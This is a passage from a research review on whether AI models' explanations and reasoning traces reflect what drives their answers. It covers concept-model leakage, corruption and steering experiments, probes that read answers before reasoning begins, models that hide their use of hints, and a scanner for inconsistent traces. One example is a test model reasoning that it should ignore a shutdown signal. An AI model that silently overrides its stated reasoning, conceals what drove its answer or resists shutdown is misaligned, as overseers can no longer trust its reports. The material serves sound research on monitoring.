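Some researchers measure how much information bypasses the concepts instead of how often it changes the answer. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of a classifier that sees only a model's concept scores from the accuracy of the model itself. For concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, the gap was 7.23 points in one evaluation setting and 15.31 in a harder one. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, it was 3.61 points in the easier setting. Such a gap shows that a bypass exists but can understate how often it overrides the concepts, because corrections and new errors cancel out. If the bypass changes 20 answers in 100, correcting 12 and making 8 wrong, the gap is only 4 points.

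Kalampalikis and colleagues measure what share of the model's total predictive value comes from its concepts. Their method is based on Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors. They raise this share by randomly switching off the side channel during training, so the model has to learn to work without it. They consider a share above one half sufficient for their purposes. But the share is an average over the whole dataset, so a model with a high share could still make decisions that contradict its concepts in the cases that matter most to a user.

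Low leakage can also be misleading, because a model can achieve it without basing its answers on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs for leakage, meaning extra information in the predicted concepts. An energy-based model had by far the lowest leakage, 0.0017 on one measure and 0.0000 on the other, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

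### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as a known weakness of models that developers hope to use in high-risk settings. Espinosa Zarlenga, however, argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it, however readable it is.

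He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the unnamed part to hold all the information about the label that is in the image but missing from the named concepts. *Localisation* requires the information about each named concept to stay in the component that changes when a user corrects that concept. If "red wing" also leaks into the unnamed part, a user who corrects it changes only one of the two copies.

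To encourage benign leakage, he added a second labelling step to training. The model labelled each training image again with all its concepts set to their true values, and was penalised for any error. He tested this on the bird photographs with 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. The model labelled 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first model's accuracy improved when he corrected its concept predictions.

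He also compared the weights in the two models' linear formulas. For each species he listed the five inputs with the largest weights, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same in both models. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. When the leaky model was trained without the extra term, it shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. He asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

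One answer is that the largest weights don't determine the total. Suppose five concepts contribute 2 points each against a species, and 500 unnamed inputs contribute 0.05 each in its favour. The concepts give −10 and the side channel gives +25, for a total of +15. A list of the five heaviest inputs would show only concepts, all counting against a species that the total favours. His model may rarely behave like this, but comparing weights can't rule it out. Running the model in Debot and Marra's two modes would show how often it happens.

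Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that partial explanations are still useful. When concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can explain its answer only in terms of the concepts it has, and it is much less accurate than a leaky model. This is a good reason to use the leaky model, but a weaker reason to present the concepts as the basis of every answer, because in an override they fail the tests of basis and disclosure that "age" failed in the hospital example.

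### When correcting a concept makes the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term covers the case where a user has corrected every concept, but in practice a user will probably check only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only some of the concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, which revises his earlier position.

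They prove that meeting the two conditions for benign leakage doesn't make corrections safe. However small the permitted shortfall in sufficiency, and even with perfect localisation, there is a model for which correcting the concepts increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because a correction changes the concept but not the side channel. Suppose a network often misreads the wings of one species as grey, and the second stage has learned that "grey wings" together with a certain side-channel value means that species. If a user corrects the wing colour, the second stage receives a combination that never occurred in training, and the label may change from right to wrong.

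The proof shows only that such models exist, so Verghese and colleagues also measured how common the problem is. They built 80 sets of 50 concepts for the bird photographs, trained models on each set, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

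They then added a second term, which penalises any single correction that increases the error. This cut the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and reduced the average size of the worst harm by about 93%, while accuracy stayed near 78%. The remaining harm is common but small, since the count includes any increase in average error, however slight. Harm was also more frequent when the concepts left more of the task unexplained, which is when developers most want a side channel.

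Marcou and colleagues take another approach and let a correction change the side channel as well. Their model treats the concepts and the side-channel values as correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates the expected side-channel values by the standard formula for such a distribution. With one concept and one side-channel value, the formula is

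change in side channel = (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in concept.

If the covariance is 0.6, the variance is 1 and the correction raises the concept by 2, the side channel rises by 1.2. If the covariance is zero, the side channel doesn't change. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that weak covariance limits their method.

On the bird task with 22 concepts, the model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to above 90% when the researchers corrected all the concepts. A classifier that used only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the model must have combined the corrections with other information from the image. This result depended on the training term that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed. Without it, the accuracy of a model with 500 side-channel values barely changed however many concepts the researchers corrected.

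The two sides of this dispute measure different things. Debot and Marra count how often a model's answer changes when the side channel stops carrying information about the case. Espinosa Zarlenga, Verghese and Marcou mainly measure accuracy and how it responds to corrections. A model can respond sensibly to corrected concepts and still change many of its answers when the side channel loses that information and no concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga's results show that a side channel can make a model more accurate without making corrections useless, but they don't show how often the model's answers contradict its concepts.

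### How far the results extend

Nearly all these experiments use standard image datasets that include the correct concepts. The "user" who corrects a concept is a program that copies the right value from a file, whereas a doctor would sometimes make mistakes and would choose which concepts to check. The experiments also didn't test whether people notice when the concepts and the answer disagree. Very little evidence comes from systems in everyday use, so the override rates here can't be used to estimate the rate in a bank or a hospital.

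One exception to the focus on images is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a language model that splits its internal state into contributions from concepts and a remainder that the concepts don't capture. Removing the remainder cut the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the developers kept the remainder. The model was weak, since guessing would score 0.25, and the developers say they don't know how the drop would grow with model size. Still, they faced the same trade-off as the developers of image classifiers.

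### Models that route each case to one part

An older family of hybrid models avoids overrides by using only one part for each case. Readable rules decide the cases they cover, and an opaque model decides the rest. For example, a hospital might send an alert whenever the NEWS2 score is 7 or more, send none when it is 0 or 1, and leave the scores in between to the opaque model. The output can't contradict the readable part, because the rules either determine the output or reach no conclusion.

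This makes it easy to be honest about explanations, because the screen can show the rule for some patients and a notice that no readable reason exists for the others. The hospital can also report the share of patients that the rules cover, which is easier to understand than a share of predictive value. However, the opaque model can't correct a rule's mistake. If a patient with a score of 1 has failing kidneys, the rule sends no alert, whatever the blood tests show.

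The guarantee is also weaker if an opaque network chooses the rule. In the Concept Memory Reasoner, one of the designs that Debot and Marra tested, the side channel selects a rule for each image from a stored list of readable rules. Another, the Deep Concept Reasoner, writes a new rule for each case. In their hypothetical example, it labels an image "yes" by a rule that requires five concepts, all of them present. A rule that required only two of the five, or one that always gives "yes", would have produced the same answer. The displayed rule leads to the answer, but the reader can't tell why the network chose it or whether the concepts made any difference.

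## Experiments that alter or probe a language model's reasoning

Researchers probe a language model's reasoning by editing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, or by reading and altering the model's internal activations. They use these methods because a language model has no separate part like an image model's side channel, which an experimenter can block to count how many answers change.

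### Inserting an error into the trace

In a *corruption test*, the experimenter changes a step of the trace, for example by writing 16 where the model wrote 15, and lets the model finish. If the final answer follows the error, the trace influenced it, but if the answer stays correct, the model must have reached it some other way. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used this test and also cut traces short, taking a loss of accuracy as a sign that the model depended on what it had written. Some larger models gave answers that did not depend on their written reasoning.

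Cox and colleagues point out that when a model could answer a simple question at once but its trace contains a mistake, the test counts the correct answer as unfaithful and the wrong answer implied by the trace as faithful. Most users would prefer the correct answer. The model could be both accurate and faithful if it pointed out the mistake and fixed it before answering correctly.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated these open corrections from silent ones. They took traces in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had solved maths word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and had the same model continue. Three annotators read the traces that still ended in the correct answer. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation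 or stated the right value directly after the wrong one. They counted it as unfaithful if the right value simply reappeared or followed incoherent text.

The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The experimenters added either 1 or 101 to the number.

| Model | Added to the number | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
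| GPT-4 | 101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

In a silent recovery, the model overrides its shown reasoning and gives the right answer without withdrawing the altered step. Claude 3 Opus did this in about two thirds of the cases with a small error, and GPT-4 in just over a quarter.

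GPT-4 recovered most often when it could find the right value elsewhere in the text. On GSM8K it recovered from 95.0% of errors in numbers it had copied from earlier text, but from only 26.5% of errors that appeared twice. In one problem with a repeated error, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The experimenters changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places. The model used the false figure to work out $173 for Daisy, then went back to $125 for Samantha without comment and gave a total of $398. The correct total is $400, and the total supported by the altered trace is $396.

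Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from distinct mechanisms, because the same change affected them differently. When they garbled ten characters in an earlier part of the trace, Claude's recoveries on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, nearly all of them unfaithful. When they instead told Claude to notice and fix mistakes, its faithful recoveries rose from 3.2% to 15.9%. But the garbled characters made GPT-4's recoveries more faithful and Claude's less so, which makes it hard to say what the two mechanisms are.

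Reasoning models seem to correct themselves more openly. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models. They interrupted each model's reasoning trace at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or pasting in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued every altered trace eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations. Most models nearly always reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

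The models often expressed doubt before returning to the problem. When a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the algebra. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. That share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

These expressions of doubt appear to help the model. Paraphrasing the trace to remove its hesitations but keep its content lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. After the paraphrase, only 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, and when the paraphrase came early, most of the traces shrank by about 60%. In logic problems where the experimenters had inserted unrelated reasoning early on, adding the word "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points, though it added only a few points after most other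 changes.

von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, so the correct answer was always within reach. They also didn't sort individual recoveries into open and silent ones, so their results don't give an override rate.

### When the last line contradicts the steps

Many corruption tests use traces that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) kept the correct steps of GSM8K solutions and changed only the number in that line, so it no longer matched the steps. The models then read the whole trace and gave a final answer.

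| Model | Parameters (billions) | Repeated the wrong answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral | 7 | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 7 | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 1% | 94% |

The table exaggerates the effect of size, because several of the smaller models received a more forceful wrong ending than the larger ones. With the same ending for all sizes, Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong answer in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The decline is still steep, but the three 14-billion-parameter models ranged from 6% to 48%, so size isn't the only factor.

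The smaller models could use the steps. In one check, accuracy was 6% from the question alone and 58% from the steps without an answer line. Who had written the steps made little difference, since the 3-billion-parameter model still repeated the wrong answer in 69% of cases when the trace was its own. The position of the wrong answer mattered far more. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 repeated it in 2% of cases instead of 59%.

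Garcia also tried the opposite combination. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 40% of the time when given correct steps and a wrong last line, and 95% of the time when given wrong steps and a correct last line.

This is a problem for corruption tests that divide a finished trace into parts and damage each in turn. When Garcia damaged the last third of the standard traces, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while damage to the first or middle third had no effect. The drop occurred mostly because the damage affected the place where the model could copy the answer, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model relies on the final steps and ignores the rest. Once Garcia had removed the answer line, damage to the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and damage to the middle third lowered it by about 6.

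Garcia modelled this procedure on that of Lanham and colleagues, but did not have their code or data. The result shows that such a test can mislead, but not that Lanham and colleagues' conclusions were wrong. Yee and colleagues and von Recum and colleagues largely avoided the problem by deleting everything after the edit. Even so, a reasoning model's trace cut off 90% of the way through may already contain the answer.

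The experiment also shows that an override rate depends on what counts as the trace's conclusion. If the steps lead to 24 but the last line and the model's answer are both 26, the answer contradicts the steps but agrees with the stated conclusion. An auditor who compares only the last line with the answer will find no override.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues looked for this in five small models, using four tasks with yes-or-no answers. The models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five are ordinary chat models that reason step by step when prompted to, not reasoning models.

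For each task, Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations from questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference is a direction from "no" to "yes". The *probe* predicts the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's activations on that question line up with this direction.

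Researchers usually score such a probe by its AUC, which here is the probability that the probe ranks a random question the model will answer "yes" above a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the range across the five models and their average accuracy with and without written reasoning.

| Task | Example | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
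|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima talks into an iPhone | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social norms | Is it appropriate to keep things clean? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports | Is it plausible that Mbappé "went in studs up"? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

On tasks where written reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning started. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped, its predictions were much worse. The sports questions fit this pattern less well. Reasoning raised accuracy by over 9 points, yet the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for four of the five models.

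Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, and changed 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism questions. So the models often reached the same answer without the reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still change it.

### Pushing a model toward an answer

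A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that causes it. It might pick up some feature of the question that goes along with "yes". To test for causation, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token the model wrote:

new activation = old activation + *α* × direction.

A positive *α* pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The researchers applied this *steering* to questions the model had answered correctly, always toward the wrong answer. For comparison, they also steered with equal strength in random directions at right angles to the probe's. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers in every case, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models, which were more resistant to random steering than the smaller ones.

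They then had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. It decided whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The table shows its verdicts on a random sample of 200 cases.

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 (apparently judging errors, since every answer was wrong) | 40 (non-entailment) |
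| **At least one premise false** | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (both faults) |

In a case of non-entailment, a model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In a case of confabulation, the golfer Mel finished above Ada according to the question, but the model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada came first.

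A perfect consistency check would have caught the 148 of these 200 cases in which the conclusion did not follow. It would have missed all 47 confabulations, because finding those requires checking the premises. These proportions don't carry over to ordinary use, because the sample mixes weak and strong pushes, and traces with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger. Some of those traces were close to gibberish. When Cox and colleagues reran the judge on the same cases, only 81.5% of its labels stayed the same.

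Cox and colleagues argue from the non-entailment cases that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. If steering worked only by changing what the model wrote, the text should have changed to support the new answer, and in these cases it didn't. But they also steered the model while it was writing the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering just before the answer. A direct effect on the answer is a harder way to explain the confabulations, because in those cases the model wrote the false premise before the answer.

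The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. Its probe scores were considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model works out most of its answer in the trace. Their steering method may also be poorly suited to such models.

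### When a model's answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a model's reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways: they applied a probe to the activations so far, they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately, and they had a second language model read the text so far and report any answer reached in it. If the first two methods predict the answer long before the third, the model has settled on it without writing it down.

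The results differed between benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the reader became accurate only later in the trace. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. In one of these, on the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

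Boppana and colleagues call reasoning after this point "performative". Some of it may still be useful checking, since a strong early leaning can change. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer for an older version. At step 38 the trace reached the difference between versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. Backtracking and sudden realisations of this kind were less than half as common per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout.

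Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison step by step, with nine models and seven sets of problems. They counted a model as committed once its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer. The activations and the text matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% came after the internal signal had stopped changing but the model was still writing. They call these "confabulated steps", though the steps need not contain a false premise. Replacing the text of these steps with other text left accuracy essentially unchanged, so the answer didn't depend on most of it.

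This measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one. If the correct answer never appears in the model's activations or its text, the measure would count the two as matching at every step.

Garcia's result looks like the opposite. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5 after each step of its reasoning on GSM8K and asked it for the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 2% of the problems correctly after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the full trace. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer fewer than 4% after one step, and the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model was similar.

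The tasks explain much of the difference. A model can recall what a historical term means before it writes anything, but a small model usually can't do several steps of arithmetic without writing them out. Cox and colleagues' weaker probe results on logical deduction fit this, as do the gradual gains on GPQA-Diamond. The measures also differ. Garcia required the exact number, whereas a probe has to pick one of four options on a multiple-choice question and one of two on a yes-or-no question. Model size probably matters too, since Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer earlier in DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its output.

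Li and colleagues found that the text and the internal signal tended to match less well where reasoning helped more, a moderate correlation of −0.42. This doesn't fit the idea that models settle early only on questions they could answer without reasoning, which would imply the opposite. Much of the correlation came from a single set of planning problems, on which reasoning helped a lot but the match was poor, and a rank-based correlation was not statistically significant. On those problems, a model may need the first few steps of a plan and then keep writing after it has found the answer.

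Garcia's two findings are also compatible. The model builds up its answer step by step while writing, and it tends to copy the last line when it reads a finished trace. A model that settles on an answer early hasn't overridden its written reasoning if that reasoning ends at the same answer.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Hint tests look for causes of an answer that are missing from a consistent reasoning trace. The experimenter gives the model a question with a hint toward a particular answer, finds the cases where the model follows the hint, and checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Cox and colleagues' summary, the models disclosed using the hint in less than 20% of cases.

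A reader who sees only a model's answer and its short explanation can also miss a cause that the reasoning trace recorded. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Such figures depend heavily on the counting method. Two automated classifiers in the same paper put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%.

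### From edited traces to models in everyday use

Inserted errors differ from the ones models make themselves. Yee and colleagues examined 74 traces in which GPT-4 had gone wrong without an inserted error. Only 7 contained calculation errors like those in the experiment, and in another 6 GPT-4 tried to skip steps in a way that resembled the unfaithful recoveries. A model may also treat a sudden wrong number as text it didn't write. Von Recum and colleagues found that even a correct step written by another model could prompt a model to write "Wait".

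The effect of model size is also hard to extrapolate. Larger models were less likely to copy a wrong last line, which suggests that they make more use of the earlier steps. But Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers did not depend on their written reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in the largest model. More capable models can answer more questions without writing out steps, so they may depend less on the trace for easy questions but still need it for hard ones.

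None of these experiments edited the reasoning of a current frontier model. Garcia left such models out because their standard instructions often prevent an experimenter from inserting a conflicting trace. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only when the weights are public. Cox and colleagues counted confabulation and non-entailment only in chat models with at most 9 billion parameters.

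Even if perfectly done, these experiments would measure only what a model does after an edit or a push. Claude 3 Opus silently corrected 65% of the small errors that researchers planted. To turn this figure into an override rate for everyday use, a researcher would also need to count how often the model makes such errors on its own in unedited traces.

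## What audits of unedited reasoning traces have found

Audits of unedited traces count the contradictions that occur when researchers haven't altered the model's reasoning. Silent corrections, which were common after researchers planted errors, seem to be rare in these traces. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found almost none beyond cases that dataset contamination probably explains. In those cases, the model would have seen the problem and its answer during training, so it could answer correctly even after a faulty derivation.

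A search for silent corrections finds only cases where a model overrides a wrong trace and answers correctly. It leaves out cases where a model reasons correctly but answers wrongly, and questions with no single right answer.

### A scanner for inconsistent traces

Santano's scanner looks for any mismatch between trace and answer, whether or not the answer is right. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each transcript, checks for six kinds of inconsistency in the order shown below, and assigns the first that fits. The last column gives recall, the share of known cases of each kind that the scanner labelled correctly in a trial.

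| Kind | What the scanner looks for | Is it an override? | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question | No | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The trace argues in incompatible directions | Unclear | 0 |
| Apparent confusion | The trace is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | No | 0.50 |
| Reversal | The trace concludes one thing and the answer another | Yes | 0.75 |
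| Abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the trace raised | Sometimes | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The trace is too thin to have produced the answer | No | 0.83 |

Only a reversal exactly fits the definition of an override. The scanner stops at the first match, so it can also put an override in an earlier category, for example when a trace contradicts itself before the answer contradicts the trace.

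For the trial, Santano labelled 60 transcripts from a test of behaviours such as power-seeking and self-preservation. Some were unaltered, and in others Santano had edited the trace or the answer to create an inconsistency. In one edited transcript, a model in charge of a warehouse sorting system reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but the edited answer accepts the shutdown. The scanner's overall recall was 0.71, and its precision, the share of its findings that were correct, was 0.96. It seems to have chosen the wrong label more often than it missed a problem, since 94% of the transcripts it marked as consistent were consistent.

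The scanner passed all 15 consistent transcripts in the trial, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 18% of consistent transcripts would still pass 15 in a row about one time in 20. All but one of the rates that Santano later measured are below 18%, so the trial is too small to rule out that false alarms make up much of them. Santano chose Opus 4.6 as the judge because it did best on these same transcripts, which probably inflates its score. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, precision was 0.73 and recall 0.63.

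### What the scanner flagged

Santano then ran the scanner on transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B. On 100 open-ended ethical questions, it flagged about 1% of transcripts from Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% from GPT-OSS. The low rates for Gemini and DeepSeek suggest that false alarms are rare on this kind of question, at least with those two models. On three sets of 100 multiple-choice questions about a model's own situation, the rates ranged from 2% to 26%. The scanner flagged no transcripts from a simulated company scenario, but that test had only one transcript per model.

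The 26% came from Gemini, on questions about which stage of a model's development a text belongs to. Most of the flags were for perfunctory reasoning, so the figure isn't an override rate. Google supplies summaries in place of Gemini's traces, often only a few short sentences long, and the scanner may have flagged them for being short. Santano suggests comparing summaries with full traces, which would show how much of the 26% remains.

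Most of DeepSeek's flags on two of the multiple-choice sets were for absent reasoning. One question asked whether the model could carry a chess strategy over from one conversation to another without working it out again. The trace was empty and the answer was "No", so this wasn't an override either. Santano proposes that the multiple-choice format leads models to treat reasoning as a formality. Such a question may also need no reasoning, like the recall questions whose answers Boppana and colleagues could predict from the start.

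Reversals were less common and were most noticeable in GPT-OSS's answers about stages of development. The scanner flagged only 7 of those 100 transcripts for any reason, so at most 7% contained reversals.

Some flags for abandonment are also debatable. In one ethical question, a mission's chief geologist wants to drill faster for water samples, which would probably kill any organisms near the site. GPT-OSS reasoned that it should refuse to give a recommendation, noted that it could add a general statement about the ethics, and ended its trace by planning "a brief refusal". It then refused in one line. The scanner flagged this with high confidence because the general statement was missing, but the answer followed the plan at the end of the trace.

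Santano dropped a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, because it returned no reasoning under its default settings. OpenAI provides a summary on request, but not the full trace. Santano also left out Anthropic's models because of cost. The audit therefore covers full traces only from models with public weights. None of its questions involved a medical or lending decision.

### Answer thrashing

Developers can read their own models' full reasoning traces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports how the company tested the model, describes a clear case from training in which the model's answer contradicted its reasoning. The model was calculating the area *S* of a triangle. It reached −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but wrote 48. It then checked the multiplication and got 24, but still gave 48 as its final answer.

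Later in the trace, the model wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, insisted that the answer was 24, wrote 48 again, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Eventually it said it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were clearly possessed. In the response, it multiplied both sides of the equation by −2, got *S* = 24, and in the next sentence gave the area as 48 cm².

Anthropic calls this behaviour *answer thrashing*. The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed 48, so training had rewarded the model more for answering 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with incorrect labels, and had also seen it in the earlier Opus 4.5.

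Anthropic's researchers also built an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contribute to an output, and traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. They applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. The oracle's output described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results are consistent with a memorised answer, but they come from one transcript. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model then answered 24.

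This case resembles the non-entailment that Cox and colleagues produced by steering, but here training pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Santano's scanner would probably have labeled the trace as contradictory reasoning, because the trace argues for 24 and 48 in turn. The scanner never assigned that label correctly in its trial.

Thrashing also occurred in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Anthropic estimates that it appeared in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 0.03%. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right answer, so overrides were rarer still. Occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing, because the model sometimes thrashed over things like variable names in code, where there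 was no wrong label. It doesn't expect thrashing to be common outside training.

Anthropic's later system cards have no section on answer thrashing, but some track a related behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the share of training transcripts in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. This share never exceeded 4%, compared with more than 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8. In one example, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and switched between them 30 times before settling on one. This is indecision about an ambiguous question rather than an override.

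Claude Mythos 5 had less of this prolonged uncertainty than Opus 4.8 but more outbursts of frustration. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) says the root cause of such behaviour is still uncertain. Because the measure has changed, these figures can't show whether thrashing itself has become more or less common since Mythos Preview.

Opus 5 also had a problem that a scanner like Santano's could miss. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. If a trace leans weakly toward an answer and the response states that answer with full confidence, their conclusions match, but the reader doesn't learn about the doubt.

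### Why rewarding only the answer weakens the link

A wrong label isn't necessary for training to separate a trace from its answer. Developers often train reasoning models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt earns a reward, mainly for a correct final answer. The method then compares each attempt with the others:

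advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A failed attempt with perfect reasoning but the wrong letter gets −1 on both the reasoning and the letter, while a successful attempt with bad reasoning and a lucky letter gets +1 on both.

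In the triangle problem, this arithmetic uses a wrong label, 48. An attempt that derives 24 but answers 48 therefore gets a positive advantage for its whole text, including the contradiction, while one that derives and answers 24 gets a negative advantage.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's answers were consistent with its reasoning traces. The model has 7 billion parameters and answers questions about images and videos. The paper compared a version trained only on worked examples with a version that was then also trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o-mini, a second language model, judged whether each answer was consistent with its trace, and human experts checked 50 answers from each benchmark. MathVista contains maths questions about images,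 and MMVU contains expert-level questions about videos. The last row is for ACRE, the researchers' own training method.

| Training | MathVista, judged by model | MathVista, judged by people | MMVU, judged by model | MMVU, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 85.2% | 88% | 82.3% | 86% |
| With GRPO | 81.3% | 82% | 79.7% | 82% |
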